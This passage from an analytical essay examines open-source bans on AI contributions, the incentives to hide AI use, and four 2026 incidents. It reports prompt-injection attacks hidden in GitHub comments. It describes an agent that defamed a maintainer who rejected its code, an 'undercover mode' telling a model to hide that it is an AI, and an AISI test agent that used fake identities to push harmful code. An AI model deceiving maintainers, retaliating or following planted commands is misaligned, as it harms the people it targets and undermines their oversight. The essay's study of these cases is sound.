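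The offer of a fast track was false. The maintainer used the missing emojis to find requests from humans and dealt with those first. Agents that labelled themselves honestly went to the back of the queue, behind some that had ignored the note. Glama published the account with the full instruction, so any operator who reads it can learn that self-identification was a mistake and tell their agent to skip such notes. Operators may not believe a project that later makes the same offer sincerely. Because the trick relies on honest answers, it will probably work less well each time someone uses it, though nobody has measured this effect and many operators will never hear of the experiment.

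### Notes that only agents can read

Other projects hide their instructions to agents from human readers. Anyone writing a request or template on GitHub can include a comment that does not appear on the page but that an agent sees if it reads the raw text. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026 for such text. Among 95 million items, they found 313 with hidden instructions meant to restrict or expose agents. This undercounts the practice because they left out most text that GitHub had copied from a project's own template.

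Of these instructions, 56% told agents not to fill in the part of the form reserved for a human, where a person might vouch for having tested the change. About a third asked agents to identify themselves. Fleet, for example, asks any agent that fills in its template to name the tool and model, and the agent did so in the one request that Nakibly and Babo examined. Only 4% were traps. One of them repeated the robot-emoji note almost word for word but promised only "a special process", which could truthfully describe a quick rejection.

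Attackers also use hidden comments to plant commands, for instance to make an project's own agent reveal the project's passwords. When Nakibly and Babo replayed real attacks against five models, one small model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded once the researchers deleted the hidden comments. Agent developers therefore have a good reason to delete such comments before the model sees them, which would also remove a project's honest request for disclosure. A visible line in AGENTS.md avoids this problem, although people who want to evade the rule can read it too.

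### Closing the door to everyone

Yang and colleagues conclude that a project serious about its ban has to enforce it outside the agent. They suggest an automatic check that blocks the merge, a compulsory human review, or a bot that closes AI-authored pull requests. The check and the bot can stop only contributions they recognise as AI-authored, so they are no better than the detectors when an operator hides the agent. A human reviewer can reject bad code but cannot tell whether an agent wrote code that is good enough to accept.

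Some projects have stopped trying to work out who wrote a pull request and instead restrict who can submit one. The maintainers of tldraw, a drawing tool, closed the project to all pull requests from outsiders. Yang and colleagues quote them as calling this "a temporary policy until GitHub provides better tools". GitHub has since added settings that let projects turn off pull requests altogether or limit how many an outsider can have open. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires newcomers to have someone vouch for them before they can contribute.

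Closing a project to outsiders keeps out a stranger's agent, however well its operator disguises it. Requiring newcomers to be vouched for does the same unless the operator first wins someone's trust. Both measures also exclude beginners who write their fixes by hand. Neither stops a trusted contributor from starting to use an agent, because that person's contributions still come from the same account.

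## The argument that bans lead people to hide AI use

Agents seldom refuse banned work and maintainers often can't recognise it, so the success of a ban depends largely on what operators choose to do. Critics expect many operators to lie. In a debate over the GCC compiler's AI policy, one commenter wrote, "Unenforceable rules that punish honesty breed dishonesty." Another replied that people who break rules on purpose "eventually slip up", because they must answer questions about code they didn't write and keep their story consistent for years. lechynte quotes both in *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it*.

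The critics' argument runs like this:

1. Operators want maintainers to merge their agents' changes.
2. Under a ban, maintainers refuse any change whose sender admits that AI wrote it.
3. Hiding an agent takes little effort, and maintainers seldom catch it.
4. So a ban removes the people who would have disclosed their use of AI and leaves the people who hide it.

The argument's conclusion can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that honest users stop using AI while those who hide it continue, so hidden use becomes a larger share of a smaller total. This is hard to deny, since a ban deters honest people more easily than liars. The stronger reading is that some honest users start hiding their AI use, so the amount of hidden use grows. This would make AI use harder to oversee, but whether it happens depends on how tempting it is to hide and what other options people have.

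### When hiding pays

Suppose an agent has written the three-line fix for the empty settings file, and its operator wants to get it into a project with a ban. Admitting the agent's part gains nothing, because the maintainers will refuse the fix. Giving up gains nothing either. Submitting the fix as the operator's own work pays, on average, if

(1 − d)mV > dS

where d is the chance that the maintainers catch the operator, m is the chance that they merge the fix if they don't, V is what the merge is worth to the operator, and S is the cost of the sanction, such as a block or a damaged reputation. The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected loss.

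Suppose m is 0.5, V is 10 and S is 20, with V and S in the same units. If the chance of being caught, d, is 10%, the expected gain is 4.5 and the expected loss is 2, so the operator benefits on average from hiding AI use. At 30%, the gain is 3.5 and the loss is 6, so the operator is worse off on average. The gain and loss are equal when d is mV ÷ (mV + S), which is 5 ÷ 25, or 20%.

The sanction matters as much as the chance of being caught. A maintainer who closes a pull request on a hunch, without blocking anyone, leaves the operator no worse off than if they had given up. Closing pull requests is also the most common measure in written policies against poor AI submissions.

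The cost of a sanction varies enormously between contributors. The table keeps m at 0.5 and V at 10, and the sanctions are invented.

| Contributor | Cost of the sanction (S) | Hiding pays if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|---|
| Someone using a disposable account | 0 | 100% |
| An occasional contributor | 20 | 20% |
| A contributor of many years' standing | 200 | 2.4% |

An operator with a disposable account loses almost nothing if maintainers block it, and can open another, as some of the people who sent false reports to curl could. Ghostty's maintainers try to make sanctions follow people to other projects by publishing a list of those who submit bad AI-made work. According to Hora and colleagues, other projects may use the list to spot them. But the list can only identify accounts, so it matters mostly to people who care about their account's reputation.

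Established contributors also take the risk repeatedly. If maintainers have a 10% chance of catching each hidden change, someone who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of being caught at least once. This supports the commenter who expects liars to slip up, at least if they keep contributing. But maintainers are probably less suspicious of people they know. A third commenter in the GCC debate has enforced a ban on AI in a documentation project. They find it easy to recognise AI in large contributions from "a non-regular contributor", but make no such claim about regular contributors.

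The value of a merge varies too. Someone who wanted the program to stop crashing on their own computer can use the agent's fix without a merge. A merge would save them from reapplying the fix after every update, but that may not be enough reason to lie. An operator who wants a public record of accepted contributions gets nothing without the merge, and so has more reason to hide the agent's involvement.

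The formula also leaves out conscience. Many people follow rules that they could safely break, and some bans openly rely on this. One project on the code-hosting site Tangled refuses contributions that involved AI at any step, and its maintainers write in *How to contribute* that "This system works based on trust." They also promise to ask about AI tools when they see the need. For a contributor who accepted one suggestion from Copilot and never mentioned it, that question forces a choice between withdrawing the change and telling a lie. A ban can therefore turn silence into disguise without adding any hidden AI use. (Not every false denial is a choice, since some agents have ticked a "no AI" box that their operators may never have seen.)

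### Leaving or forking instead

An operator who faces a ban can also write the change by hand, take the agent to another project, or keep a fork, a separately maintained copy of the program. Open-source licences allow forks, so the operator can make one without lying.

Willison reported that Bun's developers, who had written their program in Zig, cited Zig's ban and kept their fourfold speed-up in their own fork of the language instead of submitting it. Anyone can still inspect the fork's code, and the developers have been open about how much they use AI. In this case the ban kept AI-written code out of Zig without making it harder to see.

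Zig may not have lost much by going without the speed-up in Bun's fork. In *Bun’s Zig fork got 4x faster compilation times*, a discussion on a Zig forum, a core contributor to the language called AI "entirely besides the point". The fork lacked the language changes needed to make the speed-up safe, so the same program might compile on one attempt and fail on the next. The contributor added that ordinary users of the latest Zig already had a fourfold improvement by other means.

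By July, Bun's developers had rewritten the program in another language, Rust, mostly with AI. Neither side has given Zig's ban as the reason. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains that Bun's creator was tired of worrying about crashes, and adds, "I don't blame Zig for that" (quoted in Willison, 2026). *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), by Zig's lead developer, attributes the split to the projects' "diverging value systems" and a breakdown in their relationship. By Kelley's account, the trouble began years before the rewrite, mainly over the quality of Bun's code.

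The ban's documented effect on Bun is therefore that its developers openly withheld one set of changes. They were an unusual case because they had the staff to maintain a fork and were too well known to submit work under a false name without risking a scandal.

Other people responded to Zig's ban by falsely telling its maintainers that they had not used AI. Cro doesn't say how many people did this or when. Their denials therefore show that some people hide AI use under a ban, but not how many of them would have disclosed it if Zig had allowed AI.

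### How many people would have to switch

A ban affects hidden AI use in two directions, since it may push some honest users into hiding and deter some people who were hiding already. Let D be the number of people who would disclose their use of AI if the project allowed it, and H the number who would hide it anyway. Let s be the share of D who switch to hiding under a ban, and r the share of H who give up. If each person sends one change, the ban increases hidden AI use only when

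sD > rH

Suppose D is 60 and H is 40. Under the ban, a quarter of the 60 start hiding their AI use and the other 45 stop using AI for their contributions. A tenth of the 40 are deterred and 36 carry on. The number of AI-made changes falls from 100 to 51, but all 51 are hidden, up from 40 before the ban. Supporters could point out that the ban stopped almost half of the AI-made changes, and critics could point out that maintainers used to know about 60 of them and now know about none.

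The result changes easily with the assumptions:

| Would disclose (D) | Already hide (H) | Switch to hiding (s) | Deterred (r) | Hidden changes before | Hidden changes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 25% | 10% | 40 | 51 |
| 60 | 40 | 5% | 10% | 40 | 39 |
| 60 | 40 | 25% | 50% | 40 | 35 |
| 14 | 86 | 25% | 10% | 86 | 81 |

Suppose 60 of 100 AI users disclose their use, and a ban deters a tenth of the 40 who hide it. Hidden use then grows if more than four of the 60, or one in 15, start hiding theirs. That share seems small, but people who volunteer that they used AI when they could have kept quiet are probably more honest than average, so it is not obvious that that many would switch.

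The critics' argument is weakest in the table's last row. In the pull requests that Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose collected, only 14% of the contributors had disclosed AI use at the start. If a project's AI users are like them, a ban is unlikely to increase hidden use, because few users disclose in the first place. In the last row, hidden use would increase only if the ban pushed more than 61% of those who disclose into hiding their use. However, the 14% comes from requests that maintainers had labelled as slop, and people who submit careless work may also be careless about disclosure. The share is probably higher among other AI users, though nobody knows by how much.

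The two shares also tend to move together. Better enforcement makes hiding AI use riskier, so it deters more of the people already hiding it and tempts fewer honest contributors to start. A ban with no enforcement does the reverse. The critics' argument is therefore strongest against projects that announce a ban but don't enforce it, and weakest against projects whose contributors have reputations to protect.

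### The price of honesty without a ban

Without a ban, the number of people who disclose their AI use would depend partly on whether disclosure puts them at a disadvantage. If reviewers judge contributors more harshly for disclosing AI use even where the rules allow it, many people will hide it anyway, and a ban adds less to the problem. If there is no such penalty, a ban gives people a reason to hide their AI use that they didn't have before.

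The formula for hiding can be extended to projects that allow AI. A contributor who discloses AI use there still has some chance of a merge, so hiding has to be worth more than disclosing, not just more than nothing. The next table uses the occasional contributor's numbers, with a 50% chance of a merge for an undetected change and the same sanction for anyone caught hiding.

| Chance of a merge if the contributor discloses AI | Hiding pays if the chance of being caught is below |
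|---|---|
| 0% (a ban) | 20% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 40% | 4% |
| 50% (no penalty) | It never pays |

If disclosing AI use carries no penalty, even a tiny risk of being punished for hiding it makes disclosure the better choice. Deno's policy tries to create this incentive by promising "no penalty" for disclosed AI use and rejection for anyone suspected of hiding it. Whether reviewers can avoid penalizing disclosed use depends on their psychology, and experiments have produced conflicting results.

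In thirteen experiments published in 2025, on tasks ranging from data analysis to creative writing, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI, even if only for proofreading. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear. Being exposed by somebody else damaged trust more than disclosing it oneself. In an account for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann describe the resulting dilemma, in which people who disclose their AI use risk a backlash now and people who hide it risk a worse one later.

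Gai and colleagues studied code review at a large Chinese technology company and found that engineers rated colleagues who had used AI as 9% less competent. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiment and explains that the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Those reviewers marked AI users down by 0.46 standard deviations, a moderate effect, while reviewers who used AI marked them down by only 0.02. About 41% of the engineers had adopted AI.

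Butler and colleagues then ran their own experiment at Microsoft in October and November 2025. Each of 447 software engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained deliberate bugs. The commit message stated whether the author had used AI, and a label described the author as either a junior engineer (Level 1) or a senior one (Principal). The researchers randomized these details, so different engineers saw the same code with different descriptions of its author. After each review, the engineers rated the code's quality, readability and security. They then rated the author's competence and laziness, and how likely they would be to recommend the author for a job.

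Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on any of these ratings or on the number of comments reviewers left. But engineers judged identical code to be worse, less readable and less secure when it was labelled as a junior colleague's work, and they rated its author as less competent.

The simplest explanation for the different results is familiarity with AI. Almost 98% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code and 81% used it in code review, so nearly all of them resembled the group at the Chinese company that showed no penalty. Schilke and Reimann's participants came from many settings, and they judged how far to trust a person, which is a broader question than whether code is good. The AI's role may also matter. In the Microsoft experiment, a named engineer had used AI as a tool, whereas in an older study by Huang and colleagues, which Butler and colleagues also describe, programmers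 rejected patches more often if a label attributed them to a machine working alone.

The Microsoft result is weaker evidence than its size implies. Butler and colleagues did not check whether each participant had noticed the AI disclosure, and anyone who missed it could not have penalised it. Some clearly had noticed, since their written feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews with the disclosure and 7 of 236 without it. The experiment narrowly rules out an average penalty as large as the Chinese company's, 0.31 standard deviations. By a rough conversion of the published figures, a penalty of about 0.27 would still be compatible with the data. The engineers also knew that nothing would happen to the code, and they were rating supposed colleagues at a company that sells AI coding tools. Volunteers reviewing strangers' pull requests may be less forgiving.

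Research on AI reviewers suggests that the penalty for disclosing AI use grows with the amount of work the AI did. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls et al., 2026) tested six AI systems on 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, changing only the statement about how the authors had used AI. None gave significantly lower ratings when the statement described AI help with writing, code or research. All six gave lower ratings when it credited AI with the whole paper, and three did when it described a research agent whose work the authors had checked at each step. In a simulated conference using the reviewers with a significant penalty, disclosing such an agent led to the rejection of an extra 8–18% of papers that would otherwise have been accepted.

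The pattern seen when AI reviewers assess papers may not hold when maintainers review pull requests, though some projects now use AI to review code. If it does, someone who accepted a few AI suggestions has little to lose by disclosing them, while the operator of an agent that wrote everything has a reason to understate its role, even where the project allows agent-written code.

Leysen and colleagues cite a finding that, in early 2025, about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it, although most leading journals had guidance on AI. At ICLR, 64% of the papers submitted for the 2026 conference included a statement on AI use. The organisers made the statement compulsory for 2027, and all 160 papers that the researchers sampled reported using AI. These figures suggest that many people hide or omit AI use even when their work would not be rejected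 for it, but that many disclose it when they are asked directly. However, some of the ICLR statements were vague, and the researchers could not check whether authors had played down what the AI did.

Maintainers of projects with bans are probably more like the sceptical reviewers at the Chinese company than those at Microsoft. They often dislike AI, and might well judge AI-made changes harshly even without a written rule. If so, dropping the ban would give contributors who disclose AI use a chance of a merge that they don't have now, but a smaller chance than an undisclosed agent would have.

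If reviewers look more kindly on code from senior people, as the Microsoft engineers did, then an established contributor who hides their use of an agent is more likely to get code merged than a newcomer who submits the same code. Reviewers may also be slower to suspect senior people of using AI, though Butler and colleagues did not test this.

### Projects that changed their rules

Experiments on ratings can show only part of the incentive to hide AI use. Testing whether bans increase hiding would require comparing hidden AI use before and after a project introduced or dropped a ban, and no published study appears to have done so. Hora and colleagues leave whether people follow AI policies to future work. They report that Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich (2026), in *Making AI Visible, Not Vanished*, found more disclosure of AI use after projects adopted AI policies. But most of those policies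 regulated AI instead of banning it, so the finding supports the idea that people disclose AI use when asked, but is little evidence of what they do when disclosure gets their contribution refused.

Curl is the closest example of this happening, since reporters soon stopped admitting to AI use when the project asked about it. That fits the critics' argument, but the reporters also stood to earn a reward, and curl had no ban on AI as such.

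The search engine Meilisearch could provide a better test, because its maintainers switched from requiring disclosure to refusing outsiders' AI-generated content. They made the change sometime between August and 11 November, when Open Source Says No checked the new rule. The maintainers didn't explain the change in either version of the rule, and nobody has published figures on what followed.

Researchers can estimate the increase in hidden AI use after a ban without a detector by comparing the number of contributors who disclose AI use with the total number of contributions. The number who disclose is not enough on its own, because it should fall to almost nothing whether people obey, leave or lie. In the example with 60 honest and 40 hidden users, suppose the project also receives 100 changes a month written without AI. The total falls from 200 to 151 after the ban, a drop of 49. If the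 60 honest users had all stopped and nothing else had changed, the total would have dropped by 60. The difference of 11 is the increase in hidden AI use.

This calculation works only if the number of handwritten changes stays the same. If 20 of the people who stopped using AI wrote their changes by hand instead, the total would drop by only 29, and the calculation would give an increase of 31 hidden changes when the true figure was still 11. It would wrongly count the 20 people who obeyed the ban as hiding their AI use. A researcher would need further evidence to tell the two groups apart, such as a confidential survey or a check of whether the same people's descriptions still had a particular agent's writing style.

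Activity also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to the rules, so the test needs a comparison. Meilisearch's several repositories might provide one. A version of the *Contributing* guide for its JavaScript client allows AI as long as contributors mention it in the pull request, and a note as short as "Used GitHub Copilot for autocompletion" is enough. If that rule stayed in force after the main project's ban, a researcher could check whether contributions to the two repositories diverged. Some people might move from one to the other, though few fixes for a search engine would make sense in its JavaScript client.

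NetBox, a tool for keeping records of computer networks, removed its ban. Hora and colleagues found the change to its rules, which had the message "Remove prohibition on AI-generated PRs and add guidance to AGENTS.md". In one respect, removing a ban is a better test than adopting one, because people who had been hiding AI use can now admit it. If regular contributors began disclosing agents as soon as the rule changed, and their earlier pull requests were similar, that would suggest some had been using agents all along. Disclosures mainly from newcomers would suggest that the ban had kept AI users away.

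Neither pattern would be conclusive. A regular contributor may have tried an agent for the first time because the rule changed. NetBox's maintainers also added instructions for agents in the same edit, which may have changed how agents described their work. Hora and colleagues mention the edit only as an example of a relaxed policy and don't report what happened afterwards.

QEMU may offer a third chance to test the argument. Since it relaxed its ban in December, contributors have had to mark small AI-written changes with a trailer, which makes disclosures easy to count. Its mailing list also preserves patches from the ban period, so a researcher could compare what the same contributors sent before and after they were free to disclose AI use.

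## Four cases of agents that showed or hid what they were

Without a study of hidden AI use before and after a ban, the next best evidence is individual incidents. Four from 2026 are documented well enough to examine. A ban can explain concealment in any of them only if the project had a ban or the operator expected one, and someone hid the agent to get past it.

### MJ Rathbun, an agent that was open about being one

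In February, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun sent Matplotlib a pull request with a small speed improvement. The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an AI agent that ran on OpenClaw. OpenClaw is new software that lets agents work across the internet with little supervision. MJ Rathbun identified itself as an OpenClaw agent, and Willison noticed that its profile displayed the crustacean emoji associated with the software. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request as a matter of routine.

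That decision applied Matplotlib's ban on autonomous agents, which still let people use AI as an aid. MJ Rathbun's operator could therefore have used AI and complied by studying a change and submitting it in person, at least on problems that Matplotlib didn't reserve for beginners. Golin (2026) proposed that the operating system NuttX adopt the ban word for word. When a NuttX developer asked for a softer rule that allowed well-behaved agents, Golin objected that the agents' submissions would have no human in the loop.

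The agent responded to the refusal by publishing a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh, and linked to it from the closed request. According to Shambaugh, it had searched the maintainer's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the wider web for personal information. In the post, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice, speculated that the maintainer was insecure and feared competition, and presented invented details as fact. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

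In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent wrote that "Open source is supposed to be about code quality, not contributor identity." Human critics of bans make the same argument. But the maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having, so, as Shambaugh points out, they wouldn't have merged the code anyway.

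In the second post, the agent also said it would watch for a reply from Shambaugh, consider appealing to Matplotlib's other maintainers, keep contributing to open source, and record future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". It did not mention hiding that it was an AI. The agent had retaliated openly over the refusal, and in the following days it kept submitting changes to other projects under the same name.

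A ban gives an operator who cares only about merges good reason to hide the agent, since an honest submission would be rejected. This operator had less to lose by disclosing it, because a refusal was also a result of the experiment they said they were running.

### The person behind MJ Rathbun

MJ Rathbun was recognizably an AI, but nobody could tell who ran it. The operator contacted Shambaugh six days after the attack but stayed anonymous. In an account that Shambaugh published, the operator said they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data away from it.

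The operator also switched between models from several providers, so that no single company saw all of the agent's activity. A company that supplies a model can check the requests it receives for misuse and cut off the customer. Here each company would have seen only some of the requests, such as one to fix code or draft a blog post, and if one company cut the operator off, the operator could continue with the others.

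The operator said they gave the agent very little direction. When the agent reported a comment on one of its requests, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the angry reaction to the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional". They did not explain why they left it running for six more days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes their apology to Shambaugh, which began, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

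Shambaugh considered three explanations of how the attack came about and gave odds for each:

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval | 75% |
| The operator told the agent to attack, or saw the attack coming and approved it | 20% |
| A person wrote the attack, or prompted a chatbot for it by hand, and pretended to be an agent | 5% |

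Some of the evidence comes from the account's public activity. Using a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann, Shambaugh found that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack came eight hours into that stretch, which also included the original request and a later apology. The agent had researched and written its long posts faster than a person could have. Its posts used straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement used curly ones and contained spelling mistakes.

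This makes the third explanation unlikely, but it does little to help decide between the first two. Constant activity shows that software was doing the work, but an operator could have sent it a one-sentence instruction at any time in those 59 hours. Most of the evidence that this didn't happen comes from the operator, who is anonymous, had a motive to play down their part, and supplied no record of the messages. Shambaugh acknowledges these weaknesses. The odds are his careful personal judgement as the person the agent attacked, and someone else could reasonably consider the second explanation more likely than he does.

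Even if the first explanation is right, the operator may have made an attack likely. OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md. The operator's copy described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down." Agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator claimed not to know when that instruction had appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote some of the combative lines and the agent added or changed others. The file contained no instructions to harm anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

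Matplotlib's rule probably didn't cause the operator to hide. The agent already had its own accounts when it sent the request, so the refusal can't explain them. An expectation of bans doesn't explain them well either, because the operator concealed their own name but left the agent's nature visible, and getting past a ban on agents would require concealing the agent's nature. Privacy is a simpler explanation at the start, and fear of blame is a simpler one after the attack.

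The rule kept the agent's code out of Matplotlib but gave the maintainers no way to stop the agent. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account then went inactive. Shambaugh also asked GitHub not to delete the account, so there would still be a public record.

### Kai Gritun, who mentioned it only by email

Another account active that month, Kai Gritun, opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories without saying on GitHub that it was an AI. Nolan Lawson, a developer at the security company Socket who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB, found out when the agent emailed him to ask for work. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that the email began, "I'm an autonomous AI agent".

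The requests led to 23 commits in 22 projects, so nearly a quarter of the repositories accepted something from the agent. In the email, the agent also claimed at least six merged requests in OpenClaw alone. These figures don't match, because 23 commits across 22 projects allow at most two in any one project. The count may have left out OpenClaw, or maintainers there may have added the work under their own names. The agent may also have exaggerated, since the email was a job application.

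Nobody has shown that any project that merged the agent's code had a ban. OpenClaw, the only one the agent named in its pitch to Lawson, exists to run AI agents, so a ban there would be surprising. Bans are also rare in general. In the September survey by Hora and colleagues, bans on AI-written code covered at most about 2% of the most popular GitHub repositories. At that rate, about two of the 95 repositories would have had a ban, and there is a better than even chance that none of the 22 did. These figures are only a rough guide because the agent did not choose its targets at random and the survey came seven months later.

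As far as anyone has shown, Kai Gritun did not disclose on GitHub that it was an AI agent, but it did not pretend to be human either. Failing to disclose would still have broken the rules of any project that required disclosure. A maintainer who took "Kai Gritun" for a person's name would have been mistaken about who was answering their questions, even if every answer was accurate.

The agent disclosed what it was in the email to Lawson, where being an autonomous agent that could "write and ship code" was the selling point. It kept quiet in pull requests, where disclosure could have put off a reviewer, with or without a written rule. This silence fits the argument that people hide AI use when disclosing it puts them at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that a ban created the disadvantage.

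A few bans could have indirectly reduced disclosure even in projects that welcome agents. An operator who sends requests to 95 repositories is unlikely to read 95 policies, and if they know that some projects refuse AI, the easiest course is not to mention it in any of them. There is no evidence for or against this explanation, because the operator has not publicly explained the choice.

Socket was more worried that such an account could later be used to attack important software. According to CSO Online, the company described the activity as "reputation farming", in which an agent collects accepted changes until its account looks trustworthy. An agent can do this much faster than the person who planted the backdoor in xz, though many small fixes across 22 projects are not the same as one maintainer's trust. Socket sells protection against such attacks, and it was warning of a future risk,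 not reporting damage done by Kai Gritun.

### Claude Code's undercover mode

On 31 March, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, about 500,000 lines in some 1,900 files. The company had uploaded the code, along with the finished program, to a public site where developers share software. A spokesperson told Fortune that this was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*.

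One of the files controlled an "undercover mode" for Anthropic employees who use Claude Code on public repositories. finisky explains in *Claude Code's Undercover Mode* that the mode removes the usual "Co-authored-by" trailer and the line in the pull request description that credits Claude Code. It also leaves the model's name out of its instructions and adds an order not to reveal certain things. The order ends with "Do not blow your cover."

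According to a comment at the top of the file, preserved in a copy of the leaked code, *source dump of claude code*, the mode strips attribution "to avoid leaking internal model codenames, project names, or other Anthropic-internal information". The design fits that aim, since the mode is on by default, switches off only in roughly 20 to 30 private repositories on a fixed list, and can't be turned off by employees. finisky explains that if the mode runs when it isn't needed, a commit loses a line of credit, but if it fails to run when it is needed, the name of an unreleased model may enter a public history that nobody can retract.

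Critics replied that the instructions hide much more than company secrets. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, quoted a passage that bars "any mention that you are an AI" from commit messages and descriptions. Another objection there was that a company may hide its codenames but should not have an AI "actively pretend to be human".

The critics are right about the wording. Claude Code is a public product, so a line that credits it reveals nothing internal. finisky also notes that the ordinary trailer uses a public model name whenever the tool doesn't recognise the model, so the program could already credit Claude without exposing a codename. But a blanket rule against mentioning any names is easier to get right, because the model doesn't have to judge which ones are secret. Anthropic may have cared a great deal about leaks and very little about disclosure, without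 wanting to deceive maintainers. *Inside Claude Code* suggests that the mode may also help Anthropic test advanced models.

Anthropic's statement to Fortune was about the leak and did not mention undercover mode, so the comments in the code remain the best evidence of the mode's purpose.

No evidence links the mode to bans. The Slop, a news site, guessed that it was "possibly in response to projects that have banned AI code", but the way the mode switches on suggests otherwise. That depends on whether a repository is on the private list, not on the project's AI policy. The mode would therefore also run in Anthropic's own public repositories, including the one for Claude Code, where there is no outside ban to get past.

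The mode could still have let AI-written code past a ban without anyone intending it. If an Anthropic employee had used it to prepare a fix for Gentoo, the maintainers would have received a commit with a human name and no sign of AI. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the employee could have disclosed the agent in their own words, since the mode controls only what Claude Code writes. But deliberately removing every mark of AI from an agent's work disguises it, even when the reason is to protect a codename. It also misleads people who study the code later. The AIDev collection, for example, would count any such commit as human.

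The mode is not how most people hide Claude Code. finisky reports that Anthropic removes it entirely from the version it gives the public.

### The AI Security Institute's test

In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed the most serious of the four cases. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used invented identities during a cybersecurity test to press a real open-source project to accept harmful code. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its assigned task and that nobody had instructed it to deceive.

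AISI does not name the project or say whether it had a rule on AI. A ban would matter little in explaining the agent's dishonesty, because no project knowingly accepts harmful code, so permission to use AI would have given the agent no reason to be honest. The maintainer's refusal also didn't depend on who wrote the code, which would have been unacceptable from anyone.

The case is a poor guide to how agents behave when they have a useful fix to offer. AISI can't say how far the agent treated the situation as real. It had also given the agent internet access, turned off some of the public version's safety filters, and in some runs set the task up wrongly. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, thinks talk of rogue AI obscures these human decisions: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research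 group Apollo Research, takes the behaviour more seriously because agents from several developers have now chosen methods that nobody authorised.

The project's maintainers could not look up who was responsible. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems, stopped the test within an hour, and later worked with GitHub to notify the people the agent had contacted.

### Comparing the cases

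Of the four agents, only MJ Rathbun is known to have encountered a ban, and it was the only one that was fully open about being an AI. The other three cases have explanations that don't depend on bans. This counts against treating bans as the usual reason for concealment, but four cases are too few to show how often bans cause concealment.

The kind of concealment that critics blame on bans is the least likely to produce a well-documented case. Kai Gritun revealed itself in an email, a packaging mistake exposed undercover mode, and AISI reported its own test. But someone who strips the trailer from a three-line fix, gets it past a ban and never has a problem with it leaves nothing to report. The contributors who falsely told Zig's maintainers that they hadn't used AI are better evidence for the critics than any of these four cases, even though much less is known about them.

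| Case | Was there a ban? | Was the AI known? | Was the operator known? | What was the motive? | What stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Yes, on autonomous agents | Yes | No, they came forward anonymously | By the operator's account, a social experiment | A maintainer refused the code; the account went inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down |
| Kai Gritun | None shown in the projects that merged its code | Not on GitHub, but the agent disclosed it by email | Not publicly identified | Apparently to find work and build a reputation | No reported intervention |
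| Undercover mode | No link to bans shown | No, the mode removed the marks | Presumably, where employees used their own accounts | According to the code, to protect internal information | The leak exposed it, but no reported change followed |
| AISI's test | Not stated | The agent hid behind invented identities | Not until AISI came forward | To complete the test | A maintainer refused the code, and AISI ended the test |

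## What overseers need to see, and rules that ask for it

MJ Rathbun was openly an AI agent, but nobody could find out who ran it. Claude Code's undercover mode removed the signs of AI from changes that employees presumably submitted under their own names. A rule requiring contributors to disclose AI use would have applied to the undercover mode but changed nothing about MJ Rathbun, which had already disclosed that it was an AI.

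### Four separate facts

Someone who looks at an agent's pull request from outside may want to know four things:

- whether AI took part, and how much of the work it did
- which system it was, meaning both the model and the agent program that ran it
- who operates it
- what the operator told it to do

An operator can reveal any of these and hide the rest. Suppose an agent writes the three-line fix for the empty settings file. If GitHub's Copilot agent submits it from its bot account, the maintainer can see that AI took part and whose product it was. If a developer runs an agent at home and adds the Linux kernel's trailer, "Assisted-by: LLM", the maintainer can see the developer's name and that AI took part, but not which model wrote the code. If the developer deletes the trailer, the maintainer sees only a name, which may be false.

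The agent's instructions are the hardest to see. They are in the operator's messages to the agent and in configuration files such as MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md, so usually only the operator and the company that supplies the model have a copy. Even the kernel's original trailer, which Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* proposed to shorten, had no field for them.

### Who needs which fact

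| Who is looking | Whether AI took part | Which system | Who operates it | Its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A maintainer reviewing a change | Yes, and how much | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes |
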